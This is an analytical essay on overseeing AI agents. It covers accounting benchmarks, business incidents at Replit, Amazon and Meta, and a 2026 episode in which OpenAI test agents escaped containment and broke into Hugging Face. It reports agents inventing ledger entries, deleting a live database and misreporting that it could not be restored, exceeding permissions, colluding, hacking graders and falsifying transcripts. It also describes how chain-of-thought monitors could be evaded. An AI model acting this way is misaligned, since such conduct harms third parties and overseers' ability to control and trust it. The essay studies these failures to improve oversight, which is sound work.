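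Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, note that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems at work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing their output does not reliably catch errors and some actions cannot be undone. That supports stopping the few irreversible actions, but given the results of the test with 1,053 people, it is a poor argument for prompting at every step.

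The manager could review only those of the 200 invoice payments that the payment software's rules hold back, with each invoice shown beside its purchase order. If she clicked through all 200, she might formally meet a requirement for human oversight, but she would probably let the £48,000 payment through.

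## Agents in ordinary business use, 2025–2026

Bookkeeping is a hard test for an unattended agent because a mistake it makes in January stays in the accounts until somebody finds it. In 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, used a test called AccountingBench to see whether language models could keep the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the test used a year of the company's financial data and compared the models' work with a qualified accountant's.

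### A year of month-end accounts

Each month, the models had to close the books, which means entering the remaining transactions, reconciling the ledger with outside records such as bank statements, and finalising the balances carried into the next month. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountants' figures, but the gap widened as the year went on.

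A small mistake can grow without failing any check. Suppose an agent pays a contractor £2,000 a month, and in January it records the payment as a purchase of equipment instead of a running cost. Each month after that, it looks up how it recorded the last payment and does the same. By December the accounts show £24,000 of equipment that doesn't exist, and profits are £24,000 too high. Debits still equal credits, as double entry requires. The cash balance also matches the bank statement every month, because the company did pay the contractor.

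A company that tried the agent only on January's accounts would have found them nearly right and might well have let it continue. The test is therefore better evidence of how agents perform on long unattended runs than a set of separate bookkeeping questions would be.

Penrose also reported that when the ledger did not match the bank's records and a model could not find the reason, it sometimes invented a transaction, or brought in an unrelated one, so that the reconciliation would pass. Penrose's description of its own runs shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. Stronger models have since replaced those of 2025. They should leave fewer differences to explain, but they may also be better at producing false entries that look right.

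### Checks that an agent can satisfy by writing

Suppose the bank statement shows £50,000 and the agent's ledger shows £47,300 because the agent missed a customer's payment of a £2,700 invoice. If the agent now enters £2,700 as "miscellaneous income", the two figures agree and the company can close its books for the month. But it has counted the sale as income twice, and next month it will send a reminder to a customer who has already paid.

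If the agent can write to one record after seeing the other, agreement may show only that the agent can subtract. How much the check is still worth depends on what the agent can change:

| Comparison | What the agent can change | What agreement still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Debits with credits | Both sides | The entries balance, whether or not they are true |
| Cash in the ledger with the bank's total | The ledger | The total is right, though the entries behind it may be false |
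| Each cash entry with a line on the bank's own statement | The ledger | The money moved, though perhaps for another reason |
| Ledger with a copy of the bank statement that the agent can edit | Both sides | Almost nothing |
| Customer's account with a statement from the customer | The ledger | The customer accepts the balance |

The company can make the false entry harder to record by having its accounting software refuse any cash entry that doesn't cite a line on the bank's statement and a document explaining it. This is the kind of approved procedure Clark and Wilson had in mind. The software could also put the unexplained £2,700 in a separate account that only a person may clear. A reviewer with little time should start with the entries the agent made after a reconciliation had failed, because an invented entry would be among them.

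The agent's instructions can also give it a reason to make something up. If it can close the month only by making the figures agree, correctly reporting a £2,700 difference counts as a failure. Allowing it to close the month with the difference marked "unexplained" reduces that incentive.

### Accounting tests since AccountingBench

Most later tests have measured separate tasks. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 tasks, including bank reconciliation and month-end closing. The best was right 77.3 per cent of the time, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that no model exceeded 85 per cent in a later edition of the test. DualEntry benefits from results that show general-purpose models need extra controls, because its customers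 might otherwise use one.

Even 85 per cent accuracy on each task would not be enough for a reliable month-end close. If a close takes ten tasks, and each independently has an 85 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 20 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because in practice mistakes tend to occur together, and some cancel out or get corrected.

*Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary office work by giving models whole finance and accounting jobs that involve real companies' spreadsheets. GPT 5.1 Pro, one of the stronger models at the time, completed 38.4 per cent of the jobs correctly. Newer models may well do better, but neither a *Finch* score nor DualEntry's is a substitute for running an agent through twelve consecutive closes and then checking for false entries.

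### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Incidents at companies provide evidence that doesn't come from designed tests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from typed instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

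Lemkin's instruction was part of the text the model read, and no software enforced it. The agent could reach the live database with the same access it used for development work. The missing preventive controls were a separate copy of the database for development and a restriction that kept the agent from deleting the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development and live databases automatically. He said the company was also working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes.

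Lemkin discovered the loss himself, without an alarm, while working with the agent. When he questioned it, the agent said that it had run the command without permission and that the database could not be restored. He tried anyway and succeeded. He also said that the agent had earlier filled a database with invented people and misreported test results.

The public record consists mostly of Lemkin's screenshots of this conversation. In one, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", a word that newspapers repeated widely. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because it came after the event and a language model will generally produce an explanation when asked for one. The false answer about restoring the data is a good reason to check the database's logs and backups before accepting an agent's account of what it has done.

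### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage affected a service that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what the Financial Times learned from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment the service ran in.

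Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. According to Amazon, the engineer's role (a set of permissions) gave wider access than expected, and the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

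Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, since neither Kiro nor the engineer could have deleted the environment if the role had not allowed it. But permissions only determine what an agent can do. Kiro chose the deletion, and an engineer with the same access might have chosen a smaller repair, so the agent's choice may also be to blame.

The missing control was separation of duties. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers made the change without the second person's approval that such changes normally required. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This remedy supports Amazon's diagnosis in one respect, because it would also protect against a careless engineer with no AI tool. By adopting it, Amazon also implicitly conceded that letting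 one engineer and an agent change a live system without a second opinion was unsafe.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It would need to compare failure rates for changes made with and without agents to show that they were not, and it has not published those figures. Amazon also did not explain in its statements whether Kiro requested authorisation in this case, or what the engineer saw if it did. A click on "allow" would have been a weak safeguard, because people readily approve commands.

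The outage presumably made the fault obvious. Amazon wrote an internal review, but the public has only the accounts of the newspaper's sources and the company's reply, and these also disagree about a second incident. Employees described an outage involving another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said that this outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected only an internal system, but outsiders cannot check this without the records.

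### Wrong advice at Meta and Amazon

In March 2026, wrong advice from an agent at Meta led to a data exposure, although the agent itself touched no data. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used the agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. The employee followed the advice, and for about two hours staff could see large amounts of company and user data that they were not supposed to see. Meta confirmed the incident, classed it at its second-highest severity level, and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

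The post went out without an approval step, but one might not have helped much, because the engineer could have approved the same wrong answer. The more important gap came later, when one employee was able to change who had access to a large body of data and apparently nothing checked the effect of the change beforehand. Restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented this, since a person with valid access took the harmful step.

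Two hours is a fairly short exposure, so Meta's detection and correction seem to have worked reasonably well. The published accounts don't include the agent's transcript or the access logs. The logs would be more useful, because they could show whether any unauthorised employee opened the data during the exposure.

Amazon described a similar failure on its retail site after another Financial Times report. It said that only one of several recent outages there had involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again did not blame the AI tool, saying instead that its systems had let the engineer's mistake have a wider effect than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates this reply to 11 March, about three weeks after Amazon's reply about Kiro.

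In both cases, a log of the agent's tool calls would look harmless, showing the agent reading some pages and writing a reply. To connect the advice with the damage, an investigator would also need a record of what the employee did next and where the employee got the idea.

### Fifty-nine disclosed incidents

Manifold Security, a company that sells security products for AI agents, has compiled a ledger of 59 incidents involving agents, and recorded how each one came to light:

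| How people found out | Incidents | Share of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| A security control caught it | 11 | 19% |
| A later review found it | 18 | 31% |
| The damage made it apparent | 16 | 27% |
| Outsiders noticed | 8 | 14% |
| None of these | 6 | 10% |

The median time to disclosure was 70 days, and none of the incidents came with a published transcript.

A vendor of security products has an interest in showing that existing controls miss most incidents. The ledger also counts only disclosed incidents, which probably distorts the shares more. Companies seldom announce that a control worked. Suppose 1,000 agents went wrong, controls stopped 900 of them, and companies disclosed 1 per cent of those but half of the remaining 100. The public would hear of 9 successes and 50 failures, again 59 in all. Controls would seem to have caught about 15 per cent of the incidents when they had caught 90 per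 cent.

The ledger also omits incidents that nobody has noticed, and including them would move the figure in the opposite direction. So it can't show how well controls work in general. But it does show that companies have found dozens of incidents only through later reviews, damage or outsiders, which is a reason to keep records that people can still read weeks afterwards.

Lists of AI agent incidents often mix demonstrations with real losses. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* tries to separate them by recording who acted in each event, what the agent could reach, whether a safeguard held and whether anyone suffered real harm. It includes attacks that researchers have only shown to be possible, but doesn't count them as harm. Enkrypt AI is a security company, and the registry's entries depend on what others have disclosed.

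Better classification can't supply facts that companies withhold. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that reports built on public data leave out what an investigator needs most, such as the agent's activity log and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). They distinguish causes in the system itself, causes in its surroundings (such as a planted instruction), and mistakes in the agent's handling of the task (such as misunderstanding a request). In the Kiro case, the public knows about the permissions and the deletion of the environment, but not what the engineer asked for or what Kiro wrote beforehand. Without those details, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the agent misread its instructions or followed them too literally.

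### What British financial firms let agents do

Incident lists also don't show how many agents work without trouble. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) gives some idea for one industry. The Bank published this survey on 26 October with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of its 196 respondents, 105 answered the full set of questions, including those about agents.

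Of those 105 firms, 80 per cent had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to do so within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The survey distinguished four degrees of autonomy, and a firm could report more than one:

| What the agent may do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
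| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act by itself, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

News reports mostly contrasted the first figure with the last. The second deserves as much attention, because it means nearly half the firms already have agents that take actions as well as recommend them. The most common types help with office work and programming. At most 9 per cent of firms had or planned agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, so an agent like the one with 200 invoices would be unusual in this industry, at least for now.

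Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese news report on the survey, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater say they forbid their agents to make trading decisions alone. It also quotes Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street, who said it is a serious security problem when agents work around the limits on their permissions. If he is right, a firm needs to check that its agents can't get around the limits, as well as write the limits down.

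Formal oversight arrangements were more common than continuing checks. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of the firms had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, and 84 per cent had a central governance forum. Human approval and reviews before launch were also common, but only about half of the firms reported continuing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leaks. According to Báo Mới, firms had the fewest controls on conduct towards customers and markets. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* notes that the FCA had separately found gaps in auditability and documentation at some firms.

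A review before launch gives little assurance about an agent once its vendor has updated the model. Participants at the Bank of England's AI roundtables seem to have recognised this (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Several said that firms could no longer validate every model by studying its inner workings, and that agents had made it harder to keep a person in the loop. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. In the survey, about half the respondents from industry had not yet put continuous monitoring in place.

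The results describe only the firms that answered. Participation was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted when the survey opened, and firms proud of their controls may have been more willing to take part. The monitoring figures cover AI systems in general, so they don't show whether firms watch their agents more closely than other systems. Having a written policy also doesn't prove that a firm follows it, as with Knight Capital's written procedures and signed certificate.

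Agent use was much lower in a Hong Kong survey. The territory's securities regulator questioned 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30 per cent used agents in their operations and another 25 per cent were running pilots. Keen users of AI may have been more likely to answer the British survey, which was voluntary, and the two surveys may have counted different systems as agents. The Hong Kong regulator wants controls in proportion to what an agent is permitted to do and the harm it could cause, but does not expect a person to approve every action.

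### What buyers can find out about an agent

Many firms know little about the agents they buy. In the British survey, 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81 per cent relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

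Vendors publish little that would help a buyer check those assurances. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and asked the developers to correct it. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the language model inside it. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer can follow an individual run step by step.

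Unlike the incident ledgers, the index comes from academic researchers who don't sell security products. But it measures what developers disclose, not how safe their agents are. A developer may test thoroughly and keep the results private, or show them to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. A small company about to give an agent access to its bank account will usually see only what is public.

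### Logs that expired before anyone looked

A customer who can follow each run must also keep the record long enough. Sophos, a security company that investigates break-ins, reported in 2023 that logs were missing in nearly 42 per cent of the cases it studied. In 82 per cent of those, the intruders had switched off the logging or wiped the records. In the rest, roughly one in thirteen of all cases, the logs had expired, never existed or gone missing for some other reason.

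In its 2026 report, Sophos found that cases with logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year. It attributed much of the increase to firewalls, which control traffic in and out of a network and often keep logs for only seven days by default. These cases are mostly ordinary break-ins, but an investigator would need the same logs to find out where an agent sent data.

Agents' own records can be just as short-lived. In 2025 Claude Code by default deleted the transcripts on a user's computer after 30 days, while the standard event history in AWS goes back 90 days. If a company discovers that an agent deleted a database 70 days earlier, the typical time to disclosure in Manifold Security's ledger, it could still find the AWS record of the deletion, but not the transcript showing why the agent did it. Companies usually learn of a fault before they disclose it, so many will discover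 faults sooner. Others could discover them later, for example if an overpaid supplier mentions the mistake only at the end of the year.

Privacy is a better reason for such short retention periods than the cost of storage, but it applies mainly to the full text. A company could delete the text after a few months and keep the amounts, times, approvals and hashes for as long as it keeps its accounts.

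Whatever retention period a business chooses, someone needs the authority to suspend deletion as soon as a fault is discovered. Otherwise the clean-up program will keep erasing the oldest transcripts during the investigation. If the agent has been misreading one supplier's invoices for months, the transcript of the first misreading will be among the first deleted.

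## The laboratory incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the models could attack software, so OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its products. That left containment and monitoring as the main protection. Outside researchers later examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Public accounts of business incidents have lacked this kind of evidence.

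### From the first warning to disclosure

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. An independent account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The main dates are:

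| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in a cyber test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber tests |
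| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But it had good records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events, and the blogger Dubach puts the exact sum of its daily totals at 17,613.

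OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff discovered the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Neither company could have been sure of the connection from its own records alone, so the two sets had to be compared.

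Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. As with Knight Capital's 97 emails, the alarms worked. By the end of the June investigation, responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop.

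The correction in July was also incomplete. OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes that the agents had used, but the people leading the incident response did not realise that the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI then restarted tests with agents that were still looking for a way out, and these agents reached the internet by another route within about a day.

### What the records established

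Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. The board's 1.2 million entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

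To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one, much as an auditor traces a sample of payments back to invoices. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set covered a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

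The records also help explain why the agents attacked. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading software to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check.

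Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions. The two explanations overlap: an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour classified 97 as interested in the grading and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

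Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one declined to join. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. Equity Funding's fraud came to light because a former executive disclosed it, but these results are a reason not to rely on one agent to report another, particularly if the two can communicate.

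### Falsified transcripts

Many agents tried to change their transcripts because they expected the grader to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated showed a command or result that did not match what had happened. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents' reasoning about these cases concerned the automated grader and included very little about deceiving people.

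The investigators found 96 such transcripts using an AI search that they knew had missed some, so the true number is probably higher. They found no case in which an agent had successfully changed an earlier entry. They also looked for subtler falsification, but a good enough forgery might leave no detectable trace.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The agents could therefore have edited or deleted messages before then. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely because they saw no successful deletion and the agents had little reason to attempt one, but they could not rule it out.

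OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no opportunity to resolve the difference.

Agents often edited or deleted logs in their own workspaces, but this did not affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those by a separate mechanism. The false entries got into the transcripts because the agents interfered before the results were recorded, so a tamper-evident log would have preserved those entries unchanged.

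Evidence therefore has to originate and be stored where the agent cannot write. If the invoice agent controls the program that reports each payment, its transcript could show £4,800 when the bank has sent £48,000. The company should get the confirmation directly from the bank and compare it with the transcript.

Records held by outside companies may not be safe either. The agents had gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's systems, so they might have been able to damage evidence there. It would have been much harder for them to falsify the records at OpenAI, Hugging Face and the storage company so that all three matched.

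### Using the suspects' model to investigate

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned this could weaken the investigation.

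The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which contained some serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious change an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

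The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, although they noticed no instance of it. Another developer's model would have had less in common with the attackers, but it might have been just as gullible, and using it would have exposed OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

The investigators could check the number of messages and the share covered by the transcripts against a second record. Their account of motives depends much more on Sol's reading of long and obscure passages, so it deserves less confidence. The alternative to using Sol was to leave most of the transcripts unread. Wijk and colleagues judge that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

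### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the investigation, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited their public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report had more than 100. Readers have to rely on the investigators' statement that, except where the public report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

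The scope was a more serious limit. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had developed in training, whether the safeguards worked, how far the intruders got or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. It also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.

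The timing affected the conclusions too. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have given a different account of the attack.

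In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that a company with a financial interest in the outcome chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging the incident's severity. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect.

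The investigators were more favourable. They thanked OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts during a live investigation and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. But Cotra also wrote that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering access. METR's requests in July had included permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The August investigators could run only one of the two models in the attack, Sol, and training was outside their scope.

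Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They were independent in that they neither ran the system nor reported to OpenAI, but they needed the company's goodwill to do the work. An auditor with a legal right to the records would depend less on that goodwill.

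Their report is nevertheless good evidence on the questions it covers. It includes the falsified transcripts, which OpenAI had little reason to publicise, and describes its own defects over several pages. It offers much less evidence about OpenAI's oversight. The most revealing fact about that oversight is probably the June decision to let the test continue, and the source for it is OpenAI's own report. The security company CrowdStrike was hired to validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

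### One hour and twelve weeks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident during its own cyber testing and contained it within an hour. It discovered the incident by monitoring network traffic. This evidence doesn't depend on what the agent writes, so a false transcript would not have hidden the incident.

OpenAI's alert on 27 June came from a similar source, a security tool that had noticed suspicious network activity. The important difference was that AISI contained its incident, while OpenAI's responders identified the test and let it continue. The two incidents may not have been comparable in scale, so an hour may be too strict a standard for OpenAI. But OpenAI had two weeks between that alert and the break-in at Hugging Face.

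Outsiders can take much longer to find out. On 18 June an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September. The 84-day gap is longer than the 70-day median in Manifold Security's ledger. The two dates do not show how much of the delay came before the access was found and how much came from deciding whether to report it, a distinction that also matters for legal reporting duties. During those twelve weeks, the government had no reason to check its own records for the agent's activity.

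### Rereading old runs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It found that the agents had begun using the shared service long before July. An agent first wrote a file there on 20 April, and the first message to other agents, on 12 May, asked whether anyone had a file the sender needed for its task.

The review also found a likely reason for the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained a copy and submitted that instead, and the grading software rewarded it for a correct answer. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so this made the model more likely to cheat. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly level, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data,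 increased sharply.

OpenAI could do this review only because it had kept the records. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as Claude Code did by default, it would have lost those from the April and May runs, which show how the behaviour developed.

Anthropic also found incidents by reviewing old logs, which means that the controls operating at the time had missed them. The Indian Express describes the rogue agents Anthropic reported as smaller in scale than OpenAI's.

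A retrospective search is best at finding more incidents of a kind the company already knows about. OpenAI acknowledges that it had the benefit of hindsight when it improved its search for this type of behaviour. The same logs could still contain incidents of a different kind. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 cases across four companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so there was reason to look for several kinds of misconduct.

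### Monitoring the chain of thought

OpenAI's main plan for catching such behaviour sooner is to monitor the chain of thought. Unlike Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, such a monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It is usually another language model, and it flags signs of deception, cheating or sabotage.

An agent's reasoning can show whether a request to an outside website was an honest mistake or a deliberate breach of the rules, which may not be clear from the request alone. One agent in the July attack wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A monitor with access to this reasoning could tell that the agent had not misunderstood its limits.

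OpenAI already monitored reasoning before the attack, but mostly when its own staff used coding agents, not in research tests like this one. It now aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. Its report sets out how people should respond to an alert:

- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may stop the experiment.
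- If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

The pausing rule addresses the 27 June failure more directly than the monitoring does. OpenAI's responders had enough information that day, but the test could continue without proof that the activity was harmless. The new rule requires that proof from whoever wants the test to continue.

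OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the system on an attack it had already studied, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one run in 1,000, 30,000 runs would produce 30 false alarms, and staff would have half an hour to settle each one. If this happened regularly, they might start dismissing alerts as quickly as programmers approve permission prompts.

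The method also depends on models continuing to write down their real reasons. The July agents tried to falsify their actions but did not try to change their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read both. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If developers penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, it might learn to leave out the suspicious part and still do the same thing.

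Honest reasoning can also be hard to follow. The agents used a private vocabulary, calling an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer it was not supposed to have. The investigators had more or less learned this vocabulary by the end of their six days, but it had often confused their analysis agents and could also confuse a monitor. OpenAI has since found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, is harder to monitor. A monitor that would have caught the July agents may therefore miss more of what Astra does, which makes network records and other evidence from outside the model more important.

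### Outside assessors from November

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

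Apollo published its conditions in the most detail. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length, and they improve on the summer's terms in several ways:

| | METR and Redwood, July–August | Apollo, from November |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three | Six |
| Time | Six days | Four months |
| Evidence | Transcripts and a copy of the message board | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
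| Access to unreleased models | None to the main model in the attack | Some |
| What OpenAI may remove | Any non-public information outside the agreed description of scope and terms | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo may also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It will assess four claims, including that the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert controls would be detectable. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on this assumption, which an outsider will now examine with access to the monitoring systems.

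Interviews are the weakest part of the arrangement. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Those messages might show why staff let the June test continue.

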